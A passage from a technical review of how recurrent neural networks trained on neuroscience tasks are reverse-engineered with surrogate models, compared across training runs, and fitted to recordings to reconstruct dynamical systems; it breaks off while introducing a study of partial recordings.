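When a network's state varies continuously, a surrogate has to reproduce how the state changes. Linear approximations around fixed points describe single steps well, but someone has to choose which fixed point to use at each state. In the continuous-time unit with w = 2, a state of 0.1 rises at a rate of about 0.1. The linear approximation around the fixed point at 0 gives the same rate, but the one around the fixed point at 1.915 gives 1.5.

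Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, trained an auxiliary network to make this choice. From the surrogate's last state a(t−1), it computes a point e around which to linearise. The surrogate then follows

a(t) − e = J(e)(a(t−1) − e) + K(e)(u(t) − u*).

Here J(e) is the main network's Jacobian at e, and K(e) contains the derivatives with respect to the input. The reference input u* is usually zero. Smith and colleagues trained the main network, the auxiliary network and the surrogate together. The loss penalised task errors by both the main network and the surrogate, as well as differences between their states. It also kept e close to a fixed point of the main network.

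They tested this on a three-bit memory with 100 gated units. The surrogate ran whole trials on its own with much less error than the standard linear approximation, even though the latter started each step from the network's true state. A separate numerical search confirmed that the points the auxiliary network chose were close to real fixed points. These tests checked the surrogate's description of the network, but not by intervention.

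However, joint training changed the network that the surrogate was supposed to explain. The jointly trained networks had eight fixed points, typically with two or three eigenvalues close to 1, whereas a network trained alone had a different arrangement. Joint training changed the fixed points even when Smith and colleagues started from a fully trained network. The effect was small in a task like that of Mante and colleagues, where the surrogate recovered the familiar line attractors and selection vectors.

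Some researchers train networks to be easy to interpret. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, penalised a network for carrying information forward in time. When they trained it to imitate a simulated agent that tracked the values of two options, it used only two of its five state variables, and these closely followed the two values.

### Fitting a low-rank network

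Explaining an existing network requires a method that leaves its weights unchanged. In *Extracting computational mechanisms from neural data using low-rank RNNs*, Valente, Pillow and Ostojic (2022) use a method called LINT to fit a low-rank network to the original network's activity. The low-rank network has one unit for each unit of the original and receives the same inputs. Gradient descent adjusts its connection vectors and input weights to match each unit's activity to that of its counterpart. Researchers can then raise the rank until the match stops improving.

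Valente and colleagues first tested the method on networks of 512 units that were themselves low-rank, so that they knew the correct answer.

| Task | Rank | Correlation of all weights | Correlation of effective weights | Activity explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Context-dependent decision | 1 | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| Holding a value in memory | 2 | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
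| Comparison of two stimuli after a delay | 2 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.98 |

The surrogates reproduced the activity well but the individual weights poorly. This is partly unavoidable, because if the activity never moves in some direction, the weights that respond to that direction have no effect, and no amount of activity data can determine them. The "effective" weights, which omit the parts that have no effect, agreed almost perfectly in three tasks but only moderately in the fourth.

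The more important test used ordinary trained networks with no restriction on rank. A rank-one surrogate was enough to reproduce the activity in the context-dependent decision task, and a rank-two surrogate was enough for the delayed comparison. Each also performed its task when connected to the original output weights. Keeping only the largest components of the original matrix instead required a rank of at least four or five in the context-dependent task. When networks had to recall the K-th most recent input, the required rank grew in proportion to K.

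The rank-one surrogate also showed how the network selected the relevant evidence. The context cues sent strong signals to two groups of units that were not clearly visible in the original weights. These signals moved the units to steeper or flatter parts of their response functions, which changed their influence. Silencing either group in the surrogate impaired decisions in only one context, a different one for each group. Valente and colleagues then silenced the same units in the original network, with the same result.

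Low rank can also make further analysis easier. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for finding all fixed points of low-rank networks with piecewise-linear units. The computation it requires grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the number of units.

### The part of the weight matrix that a network uses

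LINT constructs a new connection matrix, so it does not show which parts of the original one matter. In *Operative dimensions in unconstrained connectivity of recurrent neural networks* (2022), Krause, Cook and colleagues studied which parts matter in networks of 100 units. Fewer than ten dimensions accounted for more than 95% of the variance in activity, but the weight matrices had high rank. In one network trained on context-dependent decisions, they had to keep the 88 directions with the largest weights, out of 100, to preserve performance. Adding a direction sometimes made performance worse. With 60 directions, the state correctly moved towards a different end point for each choice, but with 61 it moved to the same one for both.

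Large weights are not necessarily important. Suppose a 2 × 2 weight matrix has 10 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and only the second unit is ever active. The weight of 10 accounts for 99% of the sum of the squared weights but contributes nothing to the dynamics.

Krause and colleagues therefore measured how much the network's next state changes when they remove a direction a from the matrix, replacing W with W − aa<sup>T</sup>W. The recurrent input is Wr, where r is the list of unit activities, so this removes the part of the input along a. The effect at any state is greatest when a points in the direction of Wr. Combining the results from many states on the network's trajectories gives its operative dimensions, the main directions of its recurrent input during the task.

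On average, 15 operative dimensions were enough to keep the error within four times that of the full network on the context-dependent task, and 29 were enough to do so when generating sine waves. Krause and colleagues also built matrices from the dimensions measured in only one context. These worked poorly in the other context, whereas dimensions from trials that ended in one choice worked fairly well for the other choice. The network thus seems to use different parts of its matrix to select the evidence in each context.

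The choice of states at which to measure the dimensions is crucial. When Krause and colleagues used random points of the state space, the reduced networks performed much worse. The dimensions describe the network only in the regions where they were measured, and an unusual input could move the state outside those regions.

### A circuit of eight nodes

Langdon and Engel wanted a surrogate whose connections a person could read like a wiring diagram. Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, describe the activity y of a large network as

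y = Qx, with dx/dt = −x + f(wx + vu).

The list x holds the activities of the small circuit's few nodes, f is a threshold function, and w and v hold the circuit's recurrent and input weights. Each column of Q is the pattern of activity in the large network that corresponds to one node. The columns are perpendicular to one another and have length 1. Fitting adjusts Q and the circuit's weights to match the activity and output of the large network.

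An eight-node circuit modelled a network of 50 units that made context-dependent decisions. The circuit had two nodes each for context, colour, motion and choice, and it explained 96% of the variance in the network's activity on new data. Each colour or motion node excited the matching choice node, and each context node inhibited the nodes for the kind of evidence that was irrelevant in that context.

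If the fit were perfect, the large network's matrix W would also satisfy

Q<sup>T</sup>WQ = w,

at least under some assumptions about which states the network visits. Since the fitting procedure used only activity and output, W provides an independent check. The connections calculated from W had a correlation of 0.89 with those of the circuit.

The same equation shows how to transfer an intervention from the circuit to the large network. Adding a small multiple of q<sub>i</sub>q<sub>j</sub><sup>T</sup> to W, where q<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>j</sub> are columns of Q, changes only the circuit's connection from node j to node i. When Langdon and Engel weakened the motion context's inhibition of the colour nodes, colour began to influence decisions about motion in both the circuit and the large network. Weakening the connection from red to the right-hand choice made both systems choose right less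 often when judging colour.

This account seems to conflict with Mante and colleagues' finding that irrelevant evidence entered the decision network without much suppression. Langdon and Engel found the same kind of selection vector in their own networks and concluded that it is a local, linear description of the inhibition in the circuit.

### A good fit for the wrong reasons

A surrogate can match a network on every input tested and still compute a different function. For example, the parity of the last four bits equals the parity of the whole string for all 30 strings of one to four bits, but on longer strings the two agree only half the time. In the case of the email network, thousands of correct answers were equally misleading.

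Matching the outputs alone is especially weak evidence that a circuit describes the network. Langdon and Engel shuffled the large network's activity among trials but left the inputs and correct outputs in place. Circuits fitted to the shuffled activity still performed the task accurately, although they no longer described any network. Their connections varied much more than those of circuits fitted to the real activity. Among 100 fits to the same real network, the connections of the ten best had an average correlation of 0.98. The real activity therefore constrained the circuit well beyond what the task required, but fits that agree with each other can still be wrong if the form of the surrogate is unsuitable.

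Information can also be present in a network without influencing its output, so a decoder that reads it accurately can give the wrong impression of what drives a decision. Langdon and Engel trained a linear decoder to read the strength of the motion signal from the network's activity, and it found a strong signal even when motion was irrelevant. Pushing the activity along the decoder's direction had little effect on the network's choices, while a push of the same size along the circuit's motion direction clearly shifted them.

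Such interventions are the best reply to the objection because they test predictions that the fitting procedure did not directly optimise. But they test only the changes that someone tries. Silencing a group of units shows that the network needs them in one context, but two surrogates that use these units differently could both predict this.

LINT and latent circuit inference illustrate this difficulty. LINT explains context-dependent decisions by changes in the sensitivity of two groups of units, while latent circuit inference explains them by inhibition between nodes, and each passed its own perturbation tests. The networks had different kinds of units and may have used different mechanisms. But the surrogates also limit the possible explanations, since a rank-one model has only one recurrent variable and cannot contain a circuit of eight interacting nodes. Choosing between the two explanations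 would require fitting both surrogates to the same network and finding an intervention for which they predict different results.

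## Whether networks trained on one task learn the same dynamics (from 2019)

The two surrogates for context-dependent decisions conflict only if the networks they describe work in the same way. Training starts from random weights, so two runs on one task practically never end with the same weights. If their dynamics are still alike, an analysis of one network also holds for the others; otherwise it explains only that network. Whether the dynamics are alike depends on the task, the training and what one compares.

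### Fixed points and shapes

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks. They used every combination of four designs (standard networks and three gated kinds), two activation functions, three sizes from 64 to 256 units and four strengths of weight penalty, and trained each combination from 30 random starting points. Two tasks were the three-bit memory and generating sine waves. In the third, the network had to output the running sum of whichever of two noisy inputs a context signal indicated.

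They first compared the shape of the activity. Their main method, SVCCA, keeps the dimensions that explain about 95% of each network's activity, then looks for linear combinations that correlate strongly between the two networks. By this measure, networks clustered by design and by activation function on all three tasks. It did not separate networks that could do the task from those that could not. On the summing task, for example, untrained threshold networks resembled trained threshold networks more than trained tanh networks did.

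The fixed points varied much less. For the three-bit memory, a program started each network close to each of its fixed points, 100 times per point, and recorded which fixed point it went to next. The resulting graphs of transitions, which ignore the shape of the activity, were very similar for all designs. A typical network had eight stable points and others with one, two or three unstable directions. Three separate copies of the unit with w = 2 would have the same kinds of point, because each copy has two stable states and one unstable state. Of the 27 combinations, 8 are stable, 12 have one unstable direction, 6 have two and 1 has three. Sussillo and Barak's network also had eight stable points but a different set of unstable ones, so the stable points seem to be more consistent between networks.

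On the sine-wave task, the networks had one fixed point for each frequency, with a pair of complex eigenvalues that roughly matched that frequency. On the summing task, networks of every design formed an approximate line attractor in each context, but they were less alike than on the sine-wave task. Standard networks stored the sum in one pattern of activity with an eigenvalue near 1, while gated networks spread it over many such patterns. The arrangement of the fixed points along the line also differed between tanh and threshold networks.

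The graphs can be compared only if they have the same number of fixed points. Maheswaranathan and colleagues therefore discarded the networks whose number differed from the most common one, which were fewer than 10% of the total. They name this as the major limitation of their analysis. The discarded networks were the ones most likely to have a different structure, so the study shows that most networks had similar structures but provides little evidence about the exceptions.

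### Different futures after the same training

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks*, found much more variety, even with two units. Their smallest network follows dx/dt = −x + W tanh(x), starts at (1, 0) and has to be at (0, 1) at time 10. They trained it from 10,000 random initial values of W. Some trained networks had a stable fixed point near the target, and some had a limit cycle that passed near it. In others, the state passed through the target and then decayed to zero.

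Turner and colleagues also analyse a linear version with two discrete steps, where x(t+1) = Wx(t) and W² must map (1, 0) to (0, 1). It is easy to find matrices that do this exactly but behave quite differently from one another afterwards.

| First row of W | Second row of W | State at step 1 | State at step 2 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71, 0.71 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | Circles forever |
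| 1/5, −1/30 | 6/5, 19/30 | (0.2, 1.2) | (0, 1) | Decays to zero |
| 1/3, −1/6 | 2/3, 7/6 | (0.33, 0.67) | (0, 1) | Settles at (−0.33, 1.33) |

Some solutions are also disconnected from others. The lower left entry of W², W<sub>21</sub>(W<sub>11</sub> + W<sub>22</sub>), must equal 1, so W<sub>11</sub> + W<sub>22</sub> cannot be zero. No continuous path of exact solutions can therefore connect those where this sum is positive to those where it is negative. Both groups exist, because reversing the sign of every weight leaves W² unchanged. The tanh network also had disconnected groups of solutions, along with a continuous band of solutions crossed by a bifurcation. The initial weights largely determined which kind of solution training reached.

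Turner and colleagues then trained 400 standard networks of 20 to 50 units on each of three larger tasks. In one task, the network receives two pulses 20 to 50 steps apart and has to produce its own pulse the same interval after the second. In one network, the first pulse set the state moving along a path that led to the output, and the second pulse moved it back to an earlier point on that path. In another, the second pulse sent the state to a different region. Both networks performed well on the trained intervals, but when the second pulse came much later than in training, the first network responded before it arrived.

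Another task was to compare the sizes of two pulses separated by a delay. One network stored the size of the first pulse at slow points, and another stored it in limit cycles. The second network's output showed no sign of the limit cycles during training, but it began to oscillate with larger pulses and longer delays.

Turner and colleagues sorted the networks into types by reducing each one to a small graph of its responses to inputs, including its behaviour after very long times. Four graphs covered 93% of the 400 networks trained to reproduce intervals. A network's activity on the trained intervals predicted its type better than chance, but it could not reliably separate two types that differed only after the output pulse. The types also depended on the network's design, and the most common type among networks of gated recurrent units did not occur in any of the 400 standard networks.

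The two studies are compatible. When Turner and colleagues tested the summing task from 2019, they found differences of degree rather than of kind. They conjecture that the 2019 tasks constrain networks more because they require a meaningful output at every moment, while their own tasks require one only at the end of a trial. The linear example shows the same effect. If the state must be at (0, 1) at step 3 as well as at step 2, the only possible matrix is the one with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which keeps the state at (0, 1) forever. A larger network would still have many possible weight matrices, but their long-run behavior could differ less.

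### Dynamical Similarity Analysis

Fixed points are a poor basis for comparison when networks compute with passing activity, and the shape of the activity depends too much on the design. In 2023, Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues, in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed Dynamical Similarity Analysis (DSA), which compares how states change. It records activity from both networks and usually combines each state with several earlier ones, because nonlinear dynamics often look closer to linear in a space of more dimensions. It then fits a matrix to each recording that predicts the next combined state from the current one. The distance between the matrices A and B is

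d(A, B) = min<sub>Q</sub> ‖A − QBQ<sup>−1</sup>‖,

where Q can be any rotation or reflection and the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

Suppose A has 0.9 and 0.5 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and B has the same numbers in the opposite order. Swapping the axes turns one into the other, so the distance is 0. Replacing the 0.9 in B with 1 turns a fading memory into a perfect one and raises the distance to 0.1.

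Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, object that rotations and reflections are the wrong set of transformations. They count two systems as equivalent if some relabelling of states turns one into the other, so that taking a step and then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling and then taking a step. The relabelling may stretch or skew the state space. For example, the matrix with rows (0.9, 2) and (0, 0.5) is A in skewed coordinates, yet its DSA distance from A is about 1.83, far more than the distance between a fading memory and a perfect one. DSA can also rate systems as similar when they are not equivalent, because a rotation of the fitted matrices need not correspond to any relabelling of states.

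Godara and colleagues propose a measure that searches only through relabellings. They tested it on the logistic map, a one-variable system that ranges from steady to chaotic, after distorting the states in a known way. The new measure classified the distorted systems as equivalent to the originals in cases where DSA did not. However, they supplied a family of relabellings that contained the right one, and nobody has such a family for a trained network with hundreds of units.

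Another problem, noted by Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, is that DSA ignores inputs, so two similar systems that receive different inputs may seem to have different dynamics. DSA is therefore most useful for ranking networks that perform the same task on the same inputs, and a single distance does not settle whether two networks compute in the same way.

### What makes solutions more or less alike

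Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, asked which conditions increase or reduce solution degeneracy, the variation among networks that perform a task equally well. They trained 50 standard networks in each of 68 conditions, or 3,400 in all. The four tasks were remembering several bits, comparing two pulses after a delay, generating sine waves, and path integration, in which the network tracks its position from its direction and speed. Training stopped soon after a network reached a set error for its task, so the networks in each condition performed about equally well.

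They measured variation at three levels:

- **Behaviour:** they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and took the standard deviation of the networks' errors.
- **Dynamics:** they averaged the DSA distance over all pairs of networks.
- **Weights:** they reordered the units of one network to match the other as closely as possible and then measured the distance between the two recurrent matrices.

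As a control, they split recordings from a single network into two halves and compared them. The DSA distances between halves were on average about a tenth of those between separately trained networks, so the differences between networks were not just sampling error.

| What increased | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
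| Feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Network width | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalties for high rank or for many nonzero weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and colleagues made tasks harder by adding independent channels, up to 32 bits in the memory task, and by lengthening the delay between the pulses. They also required some networks to report how much two pulses differed as well as which was larger, and these networks developed additional line attractors. Each change made the networks' dynamics more alike, as the philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins had predicted. Cao and Yamins's contravariance principle holds that a harder task leaves fewer ways to solve it. Turner and colleagues' conjecture is based on much the same idea.

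The opposite result for the weights needs another explanation. A network can solve an easy task largely with the random responses it has at the start, which is called lazy learning. A harder task forces it to reshape those responses, which is called feature learning. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks moved the weights further from their initial values. When training changes the weights more, networks that started with different weights can end up further apart.

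To test this explanation, they scaled the network so that a single number, γ, set the strength of feature learning. Raising γ on the same task made the dynamics more alike and the weights less alike, as harder tasks had.

A larger γ made the networks' dynamics more similar during training, but on longer trials their errors were higher on average and varied more from network to network. Huang and colleagues suspect that these networks had fitted the trained durations too closely. In one sentence of the paper, repeated almost word for word in Huang and Rajan's 2026 blog post, they write that behaviour became more consistent, but the measured spread of errors increased.

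Widening a network normally pushes it towards lazy learning, so Huang and colleagues held γ constant while they added units. Their result for width depends on this control, because without it the widest networks on the memory task learned more lazily and their dynamics became less alike.

Some of the other checks supported the findings. Gated networks that generated sine waves responded to harder versions of the task as standard networks did, and networks trained to predict a chaotic system showed the same trends in dynamics and weights for all four factors. Similarity in the shape of the activity, measured with SVCCA, showed no consistent pattern. This fits the 2019 finding that shape and dynamics can vary independently.

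The behavioural measure compares only the size of errors, so it counts two networks as identical if one drifts upwards and the other drifts downwards at the same rate. The weight measure accounts for reordering units but not for reversing their signs, even though neither changes what a tanh network computes. It therefore exaggerates how much the weights differ, but this alone does not explain why the difference grows with task difficulty.

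The average distance between networks can also be the same for one loose group as for several tight ones, and telling these cases apart was Turner and colleagues' main concern. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct kinds of solution to future work.

### Memory without stable fixed points

When many trained networks learn the same dynamics, the task may permit only one solution, or the training method may favour one of many. Hazelden and colleagues had already found that gradient descent produced a ring of fixed points from very different initial weights. In *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks*, Qian and Pehlevan (2025) tried to distinguish these explanations by training networks to avoid the usual solution.

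They first trained an ordinary network, then a second one with a penalty that grew with how well a linear function of its activity could predict the first network's activity. The penalty ignored the part of the activity that drives the output, because that part has to be similar in any network that performs the task. They penalized a third network for resembling either of the first two.

Qian and Pehlevan's penalty measures how well the second network's activity predicts the first's, and the direction matters. If it had measured how well the first predicts the second, the second network could have copied the usual solution and lowered the penalty by adding a large amount of irrelevant activity that the first could not predict. Adding such activity doesn't lower the penalty they chose, because the copy would still predict the first network's activity perfectly.

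For comparison, they trained 40 ordinary networks on each task, ten at each of four scales of initial weights. These found the standard solutions. The penalised networks did not:

- On the three-bit memory, the first alternative had no stable fixed point for any of the eight memories. Its state oscillated while the output stayed roughly constant. The second alternative had a fixed point for each memory, but these points were unstable.
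- On the summing task, the activity oscillated instead of moving along a line attractor.
- When the task was to remember an angle, the usual ring of fixed points was absent. The state rotated during the delay, and the direction that encoded the angle rotated with it.

A search for fixed points would still find some in these networks, but they would not be the stored memories.

The penalised networks usually did somewhat worse than ordinary networks under the conditions they were trained on, and their outputs on the three-bit task had small but visible faults. Under harder conditions they sometimes did better. The first alternative remembered angles better than the ordinary networks when both the noise and the memory period were large, though it did much worse when the period was short. The second was moderately better at the other two tasks when the input was very noisy. These differences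 make it unlikely that the alternatives were just the standard solution in another form. The experiment shows that other solutions exist, but with so few alternatives per task it cannot show how common they are.

### Weights, activity and noise

*Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks* (Qian and Pehlevan, 2026) works out which solutions are best under different penalties. Its main example is a linear network that receives a number z in a brief pulse and has to output z after a delay τ. The network's output at all other times is unconstrained.

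If only the size of the weights is penalized, the best recurrent matrix has rank one, and for delays of at least one time constant the network's dynamics approach a line attractor. Qian and Pehlevan show that, under certain assumptions, gradient descent from small initial weights leads to a similar solution. The task does not require the network to hold the number steadily, so the steady memory comes from the bias toward small weights.

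If only activity is penalized, it is better to keep the signal small for most of the delay and amplify it just before it is needed. A chain of units can do this by strengthening the signal at each link. With N units, the total squared activity can fall to about πτ/N, and no network can go below τ/N. The chain needs strong connections and a high-rank connection matrix. When weights are also penalized, a rough calculation suggests that the best chain length doubles each time the penalty on weights falls by a factor of 16.

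Low activity makes the memory more sensitive to noise. Let x(t) be the state of the network when z = 1, and let q(t) list how strongly the final output responds to a small disturbance of each unit at time t. Multiplying the state by 1.01 at any moment in the delay multiplies the final output by 1.01, so the sum of the products q<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> must always equal 1. When the state is small, q therefore has to be large. Adding up the squares of x and of q over time gives two totals that satisfy

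E<sub>x</sub>E<sub>q</sub> ≥ τ².

E<sub>x</sub> is the total activity, and E<sub>q</sub> measures how strongly steady noise in the units disturbs the output. For τ = 10, a single pattern that decays at a rate of 0.1 has an E<sub>x</sub> of about 37 and an E<sub>q</sub> of 5. A chain of 100 units could reduce E<sub>x</sub> to about 0.31, but that would raise E<sub>q</sub> to at least 318.

The exact bound holds only for linear networks, but tanh networks showed a similar conflict when Qian and Pehlevan trained them to report +1 or −1 during a short window after a delay. With a high penalty on weights, the networks stored the two values at stable fixed points. When the weight penalty fell below a critical level relative to the penalty on activity, the stable points disappeared and the networks used a precisely timed sequence of passing states instead. Noise then disturbed their output more.

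Such networks are a hard case for surrogate models. In the linear networks with the lowest activity, the patterns that accounted for most of the activity were not the ones that most affected the output. A low-rank model fitted to the activity, like those of Valente and colleagues, could therefore reproduce nearly all of it and still omit the patterns that most affect the output.

Qian and Pehlevan studied memory for a single value, and interference between several remembered items could change these trade-offs. They also describe which networks are optimal but don't explain how a brain might learn the high-rank connections.

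### When one network can represent the others

The evidence for shared dynamics is strongest when a task specifies the output at every moment and gradient descent favours small weights. Networks of different designs then tend to have the same stable fixed points, lines of slow points or oscillations, with similar dynamics near them. Harder tasks, wider networks and penalties on rank or on the number of connections make the dynamics more alike. The shape of the activity can still differ, and so can the weights. If a task tests the output only at the end of each trial, even networks trained with identical settings can learn several kinds of solution.

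*Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* recommends repeating the training to check for different solutions, after finding several internal structures for the same task and loss function. Only some features, such as the relative independence of the units behind the slow theta rhythm, recurred in most runs. If one run in ten leads to a different solution, 29 runs are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the difference may be visible only on trials unlike those in training, as Turner and colleagues found.

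Training more networks by the same method cannot reveal a solution that the method never reaches. Qian and Pehlevan found no sign of the oscillating memories in their 40 ordinary networks. They also cite a study by Pagan and colleagues in which a large population of networks trained on context-dependent decisions covered only a small part of the range of solutions compatible with recordings from animals. Agreement among trained networks is therefore weak evidence that a brain, which learns differently and under different constraints, uses the same dynamics.

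## Whether a network fitted to recordings recovers the system behind them (from 2022)

A neuroscientist who records from a brain, or a climate scientist with a temperature series, has only measurements of an unknown system. A common approach is to train a recurrent network to reproduce the measurements and then study the network, whose weights can be read, in place of the system. Researchers call this dynamical systems reconstruction.

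The least demanding test of a fitted network is whether it can forecast the next few measurements. A stricter test is whether, when running freely, it reproduces the system's long-run statistics, including the shape of the attractor and the mix of frequencies. The strictest is whether it recovers the mechanism, meaning that it has the same vector field as the system, apart from a change of coordinates, and responds in the same way to interventions. According to *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, a collection of simulated test cases for models of neural activity, accurate reconstruction of the activity does not reliably indicate correct dynamics.

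### Measuring success on chaotic systems

In a chaotic system, even a perfect model soon gives wrong forecasts. In the Lorenz system at its usual settings, small errors grow exponentially at a rate of about 0.9 per unit of time, so an error of one millionth in the starting state grows to about 1 after 15 time units. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by less than 8 units.

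Squared error can even favour a bad model. Once two trajectories have separated completely, their values are like independent draws from the same distribution, and their average squared difference is twice the variance of the signal. A model that always outputs the mean has an average squared error equal to the variance, so over long forecasts it has a lower error than the perfect model.

Long-run measures compare distributions instead. Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, use the occupation measure, which gives the share of time a trajectory spends in each region of the state space. They project the true and generated trajectories onto many random lines and calculate how far, on average, one set of projected points would have to move to match the other. Another common measure, D<sub>stsp</sub>, is the Kullback–Leibler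 divergence between the two distributions, which is zero only when they match. If the true system spends half its time in each of two cells and the model spends three quarters of its time in one of them, the divergence is 0.14.

These measures ignore the order of events. A signal that switches cells at every step can have the same occupation shares as one that stays in each cell for 100 steps. Their power spectra, which show how much each frequency contributes to a signal, are very different, so researchers usually compare spectra as well.

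Göring and colleagues also define a stricter, topological test. From a given starting state, the model passes if its Lyapunov exponents have the correct signs, the largest exponent is about right, and the attractor it reaches is close to the true one. The topological error is the fraction of starting states from which the model fails. If a model misses one attractor whose basin fills 40% of the tested region and gets everything else right, its error is 0.4.

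### Regions that the recordings never visited

The system dx/dt = x − x³ has stable states at −1 and +1. Suppose every recording starts above zero. A model that keeps this equation for positive x but uses dx/dt = x − 100x³ for negative x fits all the recordings perfectly, and its two pieces join smoothly at zero, but its lower stable state is at −0.1. If the model uses dx/dt = x for negative x instead, it has no lower stable state. Göring and colleagues proved that the same ambiguity arises for any system with several basins. Infinitely many smooth vector fields agree with the system exactly in the observed basins and differ from it elsewhere by more than some fixed error. Neither more data from the same basins nor a different loss function can remove the ambiguity.

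If the form of the equation is known, data from one region can determine the dynamics elsewhere. For example, if dx/dt must be a combination of x and x³, a single trajectory with positive x determines both coefficients, which also give the correct vector field for negative x. SINDy uses this approach, selecting a few terms from a list of candidates. Göring and colleagues proved that one trajectory is generally enough if the list contains the right terms. The exception is a trajectory that satisfies an equation made of those terms. If the trajectory lies on the circle x² + y² = 1, for instance, adding any multiple of x² + y² − 1 to the vector field doesn't change it along the trajectory. Nobody has the right list for brains or climates, and SINDy fails on many real datasets.

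Göring and colleagues tested three widely used reconstruction methods on a Duffing oscillator with two basins of attraction. They trained each method 50 times on four trajectories from one basin. The models reproduced that basin but failed to generalise to the other. The same architectures could learn both basins when the training data covered both.

In a further test, 20 networks that already reproduced both basins were trained further on data from only one. The error in the other basin rose about 20-fold, while the error in the training basin hardly changed. Doya's suggestion of giving a network the right kind of dynamics before training is therefore not enough here, because training can remove those dynamics. The correct solutions were saddle points of the loss, and without data from the second basin, the optimiser could leave them in more directions.

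A related problem is to predict what happens when a constant of the system, such as a heating rate, moves beyond its recorded range. Some models learn a whole family of systems at once. All systems share most of the parameters, and a few numbers, called features, adjust the weights for each system. After training, these features often vary linearly with the true constant, so one might hope to extrapolate them. Trede, Doll and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, identify three reasons why this has failed:

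- A physical constant usually enters only a few terms of the equations, but a feature changes nearly all the weights. Small errors in the irrelevant weights grow in proportion to the feature and can cause false bifurcations.
- A change in a feature moves the fixed points and alters the dynamics around them in a linked way, whereas in many physical systems the two vary separately.
- Discrete time steps distort the dependence on the constant. Over a step of length Δ, the system dx/dt = px multiplies x by exp(pΔ). The straight line 1 + pΔ is within 0.5% of this factor at pΔ = 0.1 but 26% too low at pΔ = 1.

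They address the first problem by penalising unnecessary dependence on the features, and the second by using separate features for position and local dynamics. For the third, they derive a limit on how far one can safely extrapolate. With these changes, their models predicted behaviour beyond tipping points without data from the new regime. These predictions rely on recordings from several related systems and on the assumption that the constant enters the equations in a simple way, so they do not contradict the result of Göring and colleagues.

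### Reconstruction without training on the new system

Since 2025, researchers have also built zero-shot models, which need no training on the system in question. These models are trained on many other systems, then given a stretch of recording from the new one, called the context, which they continue without changing their weights. One such model, DynaMix, has about 10,000 parameters and was trained on about 600,000 trajectories of 34 systems.

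To find out how DynaMix works, Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, simplified it step by step while checking that its performance held up. They ended with a linear rule of two parameters, DynaBase, which in its simplest form has only one:

z(t+1) = c′ + α(z(t) − c).

Here c is the context point closest to the current state z(t), and c′ is the point that followed c in the recording. At each step, the rule follows the recording and multiplies the deviation from it by α.

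| α | Effect on deviations from the recording | Long-run behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Vanish at once | Repeats a part of the recording |
| Between 0 and 1 | Shrink | Stays near the recording |
| 1 | Persist | Can follow a cycle at a constant distance |
| Slightly above 1 | Grow until another recorded point is closer | Can be chaotic |

The case α = 0 reproduces a copying method by Zhang and Gilpin that had already beaten most large forecasting models.

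Hemmer and colleagues tested DynaBase on 54 systems, with a context of 2,000 steps and forecasts of 10,000 steps. It generally did better than much larger pretrained models and networks trained on each context at reproducing the shape of the attractor and the long-run timing, and at forecasting ten steps ahead. They then estimated α on separate systems, obtained 1.006, and used that value for all the test systems. This version needed no fitting to the test systems and performed about as well as the networks trained on each context.

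Short-term accuracy was a poor guide to long-run behaviour, even in a model this small. Choosing α to minimise the one-step error gave values below 1 for most systems, which rules out chaos, and the model's largest Lyapunov exponents had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true ones. When α was chosen to optimise the shape of the attractor, it was typically about 1.01 and the correlation rose to 0.90.

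The success of DynaBase also weakens the case for treating good long-run scores as evidence that a model has recovered the system's mechanism. At almost every state, its Jacobian is α times the identity matrix, so with α = 1.01 a tiny disturbance grows by 1% per step in every direction. In the Lorenz system, a disturbance grows in one direction, persists in another and shrinks quickly in a third. DynaBase instead stays on the attractor because its state keeps switching to new reference points in the recording. The exponents in the comparison were estimated from generated trajectories, so they include the effect of these switches.

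The rule also uses the whole context, so counting only its two parameters understates how much information it uses. It has little information about regions where the context has no points. On a two-variable oscillator, neither α = 0 nor α = 1 gave the correct flow away from the recorded cycle. Fitting α to a short additional trajectory improved the flow but did not make it exact. Hemmer and colleagues acknowledge that such a simple rule can represent only a limited range of vector fields, and they regard it mainly as a research tool.

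### False attractors from partial recordings

Neuroscientists usually record only a small fraction of the neurons in a circuit. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, asked whether fitting a model to such partial recordings can reveal how the circuit stores information. They simulated two linear networks that add up an input over time, a line attractor and a feedforward chain. In the chain, each pattern of activity passes the signal to the next and none sustains itself. All the eigenvalues of the chain's connection matrix are zero.

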